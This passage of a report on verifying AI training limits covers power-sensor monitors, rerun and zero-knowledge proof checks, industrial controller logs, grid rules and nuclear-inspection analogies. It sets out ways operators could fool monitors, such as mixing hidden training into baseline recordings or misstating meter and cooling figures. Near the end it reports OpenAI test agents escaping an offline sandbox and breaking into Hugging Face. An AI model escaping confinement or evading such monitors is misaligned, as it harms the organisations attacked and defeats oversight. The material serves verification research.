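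One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if 10,000 GPUs each had a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 27,000 a day. It would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once or investigate only a sample. The test also used a model with 168 million weights, far fewer than a modern commercial model has, and the operator did not adjust the disguises to the detector.

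The monitor's main weakness is its reliance on recordings of normal work. If the verifier omits idle time from them, the monitor raises an alarm during nearly all of the idle time on the test day, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows (about 28 minutes) that set the threshold. Training then made up 5% of the recording, enough to raise the threshold into the range of the training scores, and the monitor missed every window of one hidden run.

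A verifier can test the monitor by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This test exposes some faulty monitors but not the one in this example, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The verifier would therefore need to supervise the recording itself.

### A power meter for the whole building

Fitting a probe to every GPU would take a lot of work, so Kimpson and colleagues studied what a single meter for the whole facility could detect. They tested a program that follows the repeating cycle of training even when the cycle's speed drifts. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations, when the meter took at least two readings a second.

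Only one of eight disguises defeated the program, by making the amount of work vary greatly from one training step to the next. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result with the disguise.

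These figures come from simulated power data, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. The simulation left out any smoothing that batteries or power supplies might cause, except where the researchers added filters to test this. The results show that the method could work if real data centers resemble the model. They are weaker evidence than the H200 recordings, which came from real hardware.

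### Rerunning the calculation

None of these sensors was tested on whether a server is running the model its operator declared. Rahman and Tajdari mention a method called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, but it uses a diagnostic tool that increases running time by 1,200–5,300%. Rerunning a recorded request is a more direct test, because a different model will usually give a different answer.

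Rounding can make even honest reruns differ slightly. *TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante, 2025) handles this by saving a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values during the original run, which tolerates small differences between types of GPU. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full values in a model with 8 billion weights. A million tokens would need about 8 megabytes. Checking is faster than the original inference because the checker has the whole reply and can process its tokens together, while the model had to generate them one after another.

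Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues compare the words themselves. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely candidates, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can repeat these choices, so nearly every word should match and a very unlikely word stands out. Rinberg and colleagues developed the method to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a company inside ordinary-looking replies. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI, Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of inconsistent reruns.

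Two companies are now building larger tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an announcement from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking reruns with the same seed. Amodo also hosted the H200 hardware for both current-probe experiments. The announcement gives no measurements, so it is evidence that a prototype is in progress but not that it works.

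The other company, Lucid Computing, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This should be a harder test than the experiments above, in which the researchers mostly attacked their own detectors.

A rerun requires access that many verifiers lack. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that a customer of a closed model never has its weights, its hidden instructions or its seed. Cankaya's plan would put this material in an isolated room, which an ordinary customer does not have.

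### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check a reply without access to the model. Until recently, producing such a proof took many orders of magnitude longer than producing the reply. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, built FlashProve, a much faster prototype. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes it as progress on zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check without further contact with the prover.

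Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. The process has three stages:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes, produces a 6.5-megabyte commitment for customers to download, and covers roughly 16 million requests.
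2. For each request, the prover works through the calculation and produces a proof. One H100 with 24 processor cores handles about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The proof is 18.78 megabytes.
3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as running the same model with ordinary serving software, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Song specifies that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads text. Models read text much faster than they write it, so the ratio could be lower for a long reply.

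The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing else. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the faster everyday verifier on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The software that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. A bug there should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information that the proof is supposed to hide.

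### What a proof of one reply establishes

Suppose an independent laboratory tests a model and publishes a commitment to its weights. A hospital then sends the provider a question and receives an answer with a valid proof. The hospital has strong evidence that the committed weights, applied to its question by the agreed arithmetic, produce that answer. If the provider had used a cheaper model that gave a different answer, it could not have produced the proof.

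The proof does not show which machine did the work or when. Song describes the equivalent claim in *FlashProve-Next* as possession of a valid record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". A proof also covers only the calculation that someone chose to prove. The provider could have used another model for the next customer, who did not ask for a proof, or trained a secret model on the same GPUs overnight. Valid proofs would support thousands of entries in a compute ledger without showing that the ledger is complete.

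Song objects that FlashProve, like earlier zero-knowledge proofs, computes with whole numbers and so does not reproduce a commercial system's rounding. An honest provider might then be unable to prove an answer it gave. According to *Sable* (2026), FlashProve's test used a version of Maverick that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight.

Song is an independent researcher, and *FlashProve-Next* is a separate project that tries to prove the calculation as the server actually performs it. To save time, it checks a random sample of the steps. The chance of catching false work follows the formula that Shavit uses for inspecting chips, but a provider working alone can discard a failed attempt and try again, so *FlashProve-Next* allows for 2^64 attempts. If half of the work is false, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2^−105, so even that many attempts would almost certainly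 fail. The default settings use three groups of 105 samples, but still let a provider skip just under half of the work in every reply without detection. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation.

Song reports that proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, took about 450 seconds of GPU time. Song's tests on five models rejected no honest work in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. These figures come from the developer's own preprint, and there is still a gap in the argument that the fastest version reveals nothing.

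*Sable* reproduces a model's output bit for bit, but its main proof is not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so *Sable* suits an auditor checking an open model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the startup Attestable, which announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, also uses whole-number arithmetic and limits each request to 16,000 tokens.

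### Outside signals and direct checks compared

| | Power sensors and chip counters | Rerunning a sample | Proof of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Everything the monitored chip does | Recorded jobs that the verifier picks | Jobs that the operator proves |
| What a good result supports | The chip did the declared kind of work | The declared model gave the recorded answer | The committed model gives this answer |
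| What the verifier needs | A trusted sensor or protected counters | The model, the input and usually the seed | The commitment and the proof |
| How honest work can fail | It resembles training | Rounding changes the answer | The server and the proof use different arithmetic |

Sensors catch different kinds of cheating than reruns and proofs do. If an operator declares model M but answers customers with model N, both models are doing inference, so a sensor that only separates training from inference would miss the switch. Rerunning one of the answers would probably expose it. If the operator answers every customer with model M but trains a secret model between requests, all the reruns and proofs would succeed, but a current probe like Kimpson's could detect the training within seconds.

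A sensor gives a probability, and its reliability against a new disguise is uncertain until someone tries that disguise. A valid proof, by contrast, leaves almost no doubt about its narrow claim, provided the software is correct. FAR.AI's report adds that coarse sensor data can be an advantage between rival states because it reveals less about valuable methods.

A verifier could use the sensors to decide which records to rerun. If a probe raises an alarm at 3:10 a.m. on a server that was supposedly answering customers, the verifier could ask for the traffic from around that time instead of choosing records at random. None of the experiments described here combined sensors with reruns. Amodo is also working on power analysis but lists it separately from the recomputation pilot.

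## How programmable controllers are logged in practice

The sensors and reruns in those experiments checked the computers themselves. The programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run the pumps, chillers and switchgear also leave records, which plant engineers have collected for decades to trace faults and investigate break-ins. The usefulness of these records for AI oversight is still an inference, because nobody appears to have published a test of it.

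### What a controller records

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains EMB3D, a catalog of threats to embedded devices (computers built into equipment) and defenses against them. One entry, *Security-relevant Auditing and Logging*, recommends that devices record all user access, configuration changes, program updates, and service starts and stops. For PLCs, it recommends logging every program change, including online edits, which an engineer makes while the controller keeps running the plant. An online edit may not interrupt the process readings, so the log could be the only sign of it.

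Commercial controllers log some of the items on this list. The security log in controllers from Rockwell Automation, a large US manufacturer, includes configuration changes, backups and restorations, control system events, and errors in requests from the programming software, according to the company's *Controller Logging*. Controllers generally also record faults, such as a sensor that stopped responding. The hypothetical examples below show what a verifier might learn about a data center's cooling plant from each kind of record.

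| Record | Example | What a verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Program edit | An engineer adds a fourth pump to the program | When the plant grew |
| Configuration change | Someone alters the range of a flow meter | Whether readings before and after are comparable |
| Login | A maintenance account connects at 2 a.m. | Who had the opportunity to change the controller |
| Fault | A temperature sensor stops responding | Why the readings have a gap |
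| Process value | Water returns from the servers at 41°C | How much heat the servers gave off |

The configuration log matters because changing a setting can alter the readings even when nothing in the plant has changed. Many flow meters send the PLC an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, which the PLC converts to liters per second using a stored range. If the range is 0 to 500, a current of 12 milliamps means 250 liters per second. If someone changes the top of the range to 400, the same current means 200, and the heat that a verifier calculates from it falls by a fifth. The verifier could not identify the cause of the drop from the process readings alone.

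### Why the record is often thin

MITRE lists three limits on logging inside the device: too little storage, memory that wears out after many writes, and a network with little spare capacity. When the storage is full, the controller typically overwrites the oldest entries. If a log holds 1,000 events and a faulty sensor raises an alarm every ten seconds, the alarms would overwrite every older entry in less than three hours, including any record of a login or program change. Someone could trigger such alarms on purpose to erase the record of a login.

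Old communication protocols are another reason. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common in buildings and factories, has no authentication in its ordinary form. Any device that can reach a controller over the network can use Modbus to change its set points. The command does not identify a user, so the controller can record at most the network address it came from. A secure version exists, but both devices must support it.

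Plants often keep controllers for 15 years or more because replacing one means stopping the equipment and testing it again. A controller from 2005 may have no security log. Many AI data centers are new, so their controllers probably record more than those in an old waterworks, but a company that converts an existing industrial site may inherit its old controllers.

Even a full log can be hard to compare with other records if the controller's clock is wrong. A clock that gains one second a day is six minutes fast after a year. That would hardly affect a monthly energy total, but it could confuse a verifier matching a pump's response to the start of a particular computing job.

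### Historians, log collectors and passive monitoring

Plants store the records outside the controller. A historian regularly requests the current process readings and saves them with the time. At 16 bytes per reading, 10,000 readings a second would produce about 14 gigabytes a day, which a server can store but a typical PLC cannot.

To save space, engineers often set the historian to store a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a fixed amount. This can hide quite large computing loads. With a threshold of 1%, the record for a 100-megawatt site could show a flat line while a load of just under one megawatt started and stopped. One megawatt could power about 770 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, at roughly 1.3 kilowatts each including a share of the server's power. A verifier would therefore need to know the historian's settings as well as the data it stores.

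A log collector does the same for events. Rockwell Automation recommends sending the controller log to Rockwell's asset management software or to a collector that uses syslog, a common format for log messages, partly so that entries aren't lost to overwriting. If someone later erases the controller's memory, the copy remains unless they tamper with it too. MITRE notes that sending logs elsewhere creates problems with bandwidth, reliability and cost. A verifier could also ask for a cryptographic commitment to each day's file.

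The third method, passive monitoring, uses a network tap or a switch setting to copy the traffic between the PLCs, the operators' screens and the engineers' computers, and software interprets the commands. It does not depend on the PLC's ability to log, so it can detect that an engineer's laptop has loaded a new program onto a PLC that keeps no record of this. Because the monitor only receives copies of the traffic, it is unlikely to disturb fragile old equipment. It misses changes made by plugging a laptop directly into the controller, and encryption can hide the content of commands.

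Many plants still lack adequate network monitoring. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that only 46% of the industrial sites the company assessed had it. Dragos sells such monitoring, and its customers may not be typical.

Someone also has to review the data. To confirm energy savings, Traber and colleagues suggest reviewing a data center's stored readings monthly or quarterly, which they consider an improvement on checking once a year. A verifier who reviewed the readings every three months might not discover a training run until after it had finished.

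### What the general standards ask for

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, and its part 4-2 covers individual components such as PLCs. MITRE links its logging advice to two requirements in that part. CR 2.8 covers auditable events, which a component must be able to record, and CR 3.7 covers error handling, which should not give attackers useful information. MITRE has a similar concern about logs, which can expose passwords, keys or the contents of memory if they are written carelessly. Because the standard only requires that a PLC be able to record events, a PLC can comply even if the plant's owner leaves its log switched off or never collects it.

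NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, whose third revision was published in September 2023, is voluntary guidance for companies. Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope* explains that this revision extended the guide from industrial control systems to operational technology in general. The revision also added an "overlay" that adapts NIST's catalog of security controls to such equipment. The catalog includes a family of controls on audit records. NIST counts building automation and systems that monitor the physical environment as operational technology, so the guide covers a data center's cooling plant, although its best-known uses are in factories and utilities.

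### Mandatory rules for the power grid

The most specific logging rules apply to electricity companies in North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the US they become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The rules show what a regulator has managed to require from plants that mix old and new equipment, though they do not cover the control systems of an ordinary data center.

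NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires grid companies to log successful and failed logins, other failed access attempts, and malicious software on their more important control systems. They must set up alerts for malicious software and for failures of the logging itself. They must keep the logs of the most critical systems for at least 90 days and review a summary or sample of them at least every 15 days.

These requirements have exceptions. A company must log only what its equipment is capable of logging, so it does not have to replace a PLC that cannot record logins. The 90-day retention period applies only "where technically feasible". The minimum list of events also omits process readings and program changes, though a separate standard, CIP-010, addresses program changes. If an AI treaty copied the 90-day period and inspectors came once a year, the operator could delete the first nine months of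 logs before each visit.

In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised security standards. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* shows that the package included CIP-007-7, the successor to the current version. Dragos gives July 1, 2028 as the effective date for the terms these revisions introduced.

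CIP-015 deals with passive monitoring. Earlier rules concentrated on the boundary of a company's control network. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that this left a gap, because an employee or vendor with authorized access could still cause harm, and an intruder who got past the boundary could move between devices unnoticed. NERC's *CIP-015-1* has three main requirements:

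1. The company collects data on network activity inside the boundary, detects anything unusual and evaluates it.
2. It keeps the data about unusual activity at least until it has finished dealing with the matter.
3. It protects the monitoring data from unauthorized deletion or modification.

FERC approved this version in 2025 but ordered NERC to extend it to certain systems outside the boundary, such as those that control electronic and physical access. According to Dragos, FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026. The American Public Power Association also reported the approval. Dragos gives the following timetable for companies under FERC's authority.

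| Date | What becomes enforceable |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | CIP-015-1, at control centers and backup control centers |
| October 1, 2029 | CIP-015-2 replaces it and adds the access-control systems of those centers |
| October 1, 2030 | Monitoring at the remaining medium-impact sites with outside connections, such as substations and power plants |
| October 1, 2031 | Access-control systems at those remaining sites |

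CIP-015 would be a poor model for AI oversight without changes, for two reasons. First, companies need not keep data about normal activity, and traffic on the cooling plant's network might look normal throughout a secret six-week training run. Second, the standard is designed for cases where the plant's owner is the victim of an attack. Its third requirement prohibits unauthorized deletion, but in AI oversight the owner is under suspicion and could authorize the deletion.

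### AI inside the control system

Some plants now use AI to adjust their equipment, and those adjustments also need to be logged. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries have published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to learn the risks particular to AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance for it, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback.

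In *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an opinion article from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer Steve Yates writes that a PLC holds its program and safety rules locally, so it keeps working when the network fails. Industrial AI systems often run locally too, but send their decision logs to a cloud service. If the connection fails, the AI may keep making decisions that nobody can reconstruct later. Yates notes that even a connection with 99.9% uptime can be down for nearly nine hours a year.

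In a data center, an AI system might lower the cooling water temperature on a hot afternoon to save energy in the evening. The cooling plant's power use would rise and then fall while the computing load stayed the same, and a verifier without the AI's log could misread the change.

### New grid rules for data centers

Data centers are about to come under mandatory grid rules. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that the reliability framework had until now treated them mainly as ordinary customers. This is changing because a large data center can alter its demand within seconds. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC reviewed about 33,300 megawatts of operating data centers. Grid models could not predict how 77% of this load would behave in a disturbance.

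On July 16, 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file the first standards by December 31 and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. A presentation by NERC (2026) gives a draft definition of a computational load that explicitly includes AI training. Sites would have to register if they draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more.

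NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists a draft standard on operational data and communications and another on disturbance monitoring. The comment period closed on September 18. In its *Level 3 Alert* (2026), the most urgent kind of warning it issues, NERC asked grid companies to act immediately on several matters, including fault recorders and other instruments at these sites. A fault recorder typically captures voltage and current in great detail for the few seconds around a disturbance, so it would help in studying a sudden drop in load but would not provide a continuous record of a month's computing.

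Grid operators are also creating registers. In November 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, asked FERC to approve one for single-site loads of 50 megawatts or more. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), the register would set a baseline for each site's current service, and PJM would study any request for an increase. FERC has not yet decided.

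These measures could help a verifier because they would give records of a site's size and power use to an organization other than its operator. None of them aims to reveal what a data center computes. The 50-megawatt threshold also excludes a lot of computing. A site with 49 megawatts of H100s running at full speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

### The most computing that a given amount of energy allows

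Every operation on a chip takes energy, so a power record sets an upper limit on computing even if it does not show the computing itself. Ansari mentions this conversion from energy to approximate FLOP as a use for power monitoring in international agreements. The limit is:

largest possible FLOP = energy in joules × FLOP per joule

A 100-megawatt computing load running for 30 days uses 10⁸ watts × 2,592,000 seconds, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ joules. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. This is about 7.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, so the month's electricity allows at most 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

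If the meter reads 5% too low, the operator can perform another 10²⁵ FLOP without the verifier knowing. The gap is larger for newer chips and for lower-precision number formats, which chips process faster. The table uses rounded manufacturer's specifications and assumes that NVIDIA's newer B200 draws 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power.

| Chip and number format | FLOP per joule | Limit for the month | Hidden by a 5% error | Error that hides 10²⁵ FLOP |
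|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.1% |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5% |
| B200, 16-bit | 1.25 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1% |
| B200, 8-bit | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5% |

A verifier who thinks a site uses H100s with 16-bit numbers, when it has B200s with 8-bit numbers, would set the limit at less than a third of its true value. The calculation therefore needs a reliable inventory of the chips, and the verifier should assume the fastest number format that could be useful for training.

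These figures assume peak speed. At 40% of peak, the H100 site would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the month, and hiding 10²⁵ would take a metering error of nearly 13%. But the error from a meter that always reads 5% low accumulates, so over a year the H100 site could hide 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed. To keep the hidden total below 10²⁵ for the whole year, the meter would have to be accurate to about 0.4%.

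A meter at the site's boundary also measures the cooling plant's power, which the verifier has to subtract, so a wrong cooling figure causes an error even if the meter is accurate. Suppose the meter reads 120 megawatts and the cooling uses 20, but the operator claims it uses 25. The operator has then hidden 5% of the computing load without tampering with the meter. Relying on the chillers' data sheets could cause a similar error. Traber and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's efficiency figure often applies to one standard condition and does not represent long-term operation. Separate meters for the cooling equipment would be better, and they say that data centers are more likely to have them than most commercial buildings.

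The cooling controllers also allow an independent check, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

heat in kilowatts = water flow in kilograms per second × 4.19 × temperature rise in °C

If 2,400 kilograms of water pass through the servers each second and warm up by 10°C, the servers are giving off about 100 megawatts of heat. An error of half a degree in the temperature rise changes the result by 5%, so this method is probably no more precise than the power meter. But it uses different instruments, so an operator who wanted to hide 30 megawatts would have to falsify both the electrical and water readings and keep them consistent.

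The energy limit rules out the most at small sites. With half a megawatt of computing load, neither chip could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, even with 4-bit numbers, which the B200 supports but developers rarely use for training. At a large site, the limit is too high to rule out much. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is 0.15% of the power of a 100-megawatt site, which is less than the error of most meters.

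### What plant records could add to AI oversight

The clearest use would be to expose a load that the operator did not declare. If a company says its site runs 60 megawatts of servers but the cooling plant has removed 100 megawatts of heat every day for a month, the company has to explain the other 40 megawatts, enough for about 31,000 H100s. If a compute ledger accounted for only 60 megawatts of work, the verifier could likewise estimate the size of the gap without access to any of the computers.

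Plant records could also contradict a claim that a building stood idle. An unused hall needs little cooling, so pumps that ran at high speed from April would cast doubt on a claim that the servers arrived in June. Engineers might have been testing the cooling, as they often do before a new hall opens, using load banks (large electric heaters that imitate servers). But a test usually takes only days or weeks, and the operator should have the contractor's records of it.

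The event logs may be more useful than the readings for dating an expansion. A new cooling circuit requires new pumps and sensors, and an engineer has to add them to the PLC's program before the circuit can run. The verifier could then compare the dates of the program edit, the first readings from the new sensors and the first rise in temperature with chip deliveries and the grid operator's register. However, a controller that keeps only its latest thousand events may have lost the record of the edit long before anyone asks for it.

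Records from inside the plant can also show power use that grid records miss. DNV's *FERC Order RD26-7-000* (2026) describes how more than three gigawatts of load suddenly disappeared from PJM's system in July 2026 when data centers switched to backup power. A grid meter would have shown the sites drawing much less power, although their computers may have kept working. The controllers on the backup generators would normally record when the generators started and how much power they produced. These records matter more at sites with their own gas turbines, where an operator could run extra chips without drawing more power from the grid.

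All these uses require a verifier who knows about the site, receives the records and can trust the instruments. Ansari notes that infrared images can help find an undeclared data center by its heat. If several companies share a building, one cooling plant may serve them all, and its records would then show only their combined load.

Even complete and unfalsified records would not identify the model or the purpose of the work. Six weeks of training a new model could leave nearly the same plant records as six weeks of serving customers at a steady rate, and Ansari adds that climate simulations and financial modeling can also use a lot of power. If the company with the unexplained 40 megawatts said it had been running climate simulations, its cooling plant records could not confirm or refute the claim.

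## What records showed in real cases

Nobody has yet used chip or plant records to verify a limit on AI training. The closest experience comes from nuclear inspectors, who have used cameras and seals in other people's plants for decades, and from investigators who examined sabotaged controllers. In 2026, AI companies also had to use logs to work out what their own agents had done.

### Instruments in someone else's nuclear plant

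The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. The operator reports how much uranium or plutonium it holds, and inspectors weigh and sample the material to see whether any is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 60, inspectors expect to find 90. If they measure 89.7, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 0.3 kilograms.

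Inspectors cannot be present all the time, so the IAEA leaves instruments at nuclear facilities. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and some electronic seals also record the time of each opening. Cameras photograph storage pools and doors. They sit in tamper-evident housings and sign each image digitally, so a substituted image would fail the signature check. Radiation detectors at some reactors count the spent fuel as it leaves the core. The instruments overlap, so if an inspector finds a broken seal, the camera images may show who approached the container.

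Some plants already measure what the IAEA wants to know, such as the level of liquid in a tank. Sharing the operator's instrument saves money and space, but the IAEA must still be able to reach its own conclusion. It can do this by taking the signal close to the sensor, running it through a protected cable to its own recorder, and checking the calibration independently. A verifier could do the same with a flow meter in a data center's cooling plant, taking the signal before it reaches a PLC whose settings an engineer can change.

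The IAEA also aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material (8 kilograms for plutonium) within roughly the time a state would need to turn it into a weapon. The deadline is one month for material that needs little further processing, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI, the deadline would depend on the length of a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month on 10,000 modern accelerators, so a verifier who wanted to stop it would have to read the records every week or two.

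### The recordings that stayed in Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted extra monitoring, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The US left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the data from this equipment. The cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the US lifted its sanctions. From September 2021, inspectors could service the cameras and change the storage cards, which stayed in Iran under Iranian and IAEA seals.

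In June 2021, sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one camera and badly damaged another. When Iran later showed the IAEA the remains, the storage unit of the destroyed camera was missing. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras along with other instruments. The IAEA then reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges and parts Iran had produced.

For about 16 months, cameras that the verifier had built and sealed made a record that the verifier could not read. A cryptographic commitment would not have solved this problem, because it cannot force the prover to hand over the record.

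Inspectors knew more about the enriched uranium because Iran's basic safeguards agreement still let them measure it. The IAEA estimated that on June 13, 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors then lost access to the bombed sites, and in November 2025 the IAEA still could not confirm where this uranium was.

### Why computation is harder to check afterwards

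If inspectors regain access to the uranium, they can weigh it again to find out how much is missing, but computation leaves no material to weigh. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that stood idle, and the electricity it used has become heat. The trained model is a file, which the operator can copy to another country or delete.

After a gap in the record, inspectors could still count the chips, but the count would give only an upper limit on how much computing was done during the gap. Unexplained hours in a compute ledger have the same limitation. Iran's centrifuge parts are a closer parallel than its uranium, because the IAEA depended on continuous camera footage to know how many parts there were. Shavit's on-chip hashes are meant to solve this problem by having each chip keep a trace of its work.

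According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, a missile silo is large, fixed and easy to distinguish from a civilian building, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large AI cluster is as easy to see as a silo, but its purpose is hard to determine because the same chips can serve customers, scientists and the military. An inspector who looks closely enough to distinguish these uses may also learn how quickly the state could mobilize its computing power.

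The article also describes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the US asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three. Neither figure came from a technical expert, because each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Two states that relied on a power sensor with a known rate of false alarms would face a similar negotiation, and their agreement might also exclude the work that is hardest to classify.

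According to the article, the comparison probably does not extend to motives. Some arms control agreements rested partly on each side accepting that neither could get ahead. A state that expects a permanent advantage from AI has less reason to let a rival watch its progress.

### Natanz: normal readings from damaged machines

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had altered PLCs at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges. During the attack, the operators' screens could show normal readings. A data historian recording from the same controllers would have stored the same false values.

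The IAEA's cameras did not depend on those controllers. *The Washington Post* reported in 2011 that the footage showed workers removing more than a tenth of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges within about six months. The inspectors could see that many machines were failing, but not why. Centrifuges often break for ordinary reasons, and the cameras were meant to detect diverted uranium.

Each copy of Stuxnet recorded which computers it had passed through and when. Using 3,280 copies, the security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organizations in Iran, the earliest in June 2009. In 2013, Symantec identified an older version that had gone unrecognized since someone submitted it to a public malware scanner in November 2007. The number of centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed is still an estimate, because Iran has not published the plant's records.

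### Triton: a shutdown that looked like a fault

A safety controller is a separate PLC that stops a plant when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In August 2017, several of these controllers shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found that an engineer's computer contained malicious software, later called Triton, that could reprogram the controllers. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident. The controllers have redundant processors that check one another, and one of these checks had failed.

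The plant had already had a shutdown in June. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said publicly in 2019 that the earlier examination had treated that shutdown as an ordinary fault. The intruders kept their access for another two months. FireEye later found that they had been in the company's networks for almost a year before they reached the safety engineers' computer. Investigators recovered the tools but not a final program for causing damage, so what the intruders planned to do next is uncertain.

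Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening a valve at a dam in Bremanger in April 2025. About 500 liters of water a second escaped for four hours before anyone stopped it. A working flow meter would have recorded the increase almost as soon as the valve opened.

### Two halves of one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI reports that its agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held part of the evidence.

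Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorting through the company's security telemetry flagged the intrusion. The company announced the intrusion on July 16, when it still didn't know which AI model was responsible. It used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Commercial models refused to process the logs because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own servers.

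*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a later Hugging Face timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Some of the most useful evidence came from another customer's rented server, which the agents had used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server and matched them with its own. If the agents had deleted those logs first, Hugging Face would have had to rely mainly on its own records.

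OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity on its own research systems, but nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

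### What the inside records added

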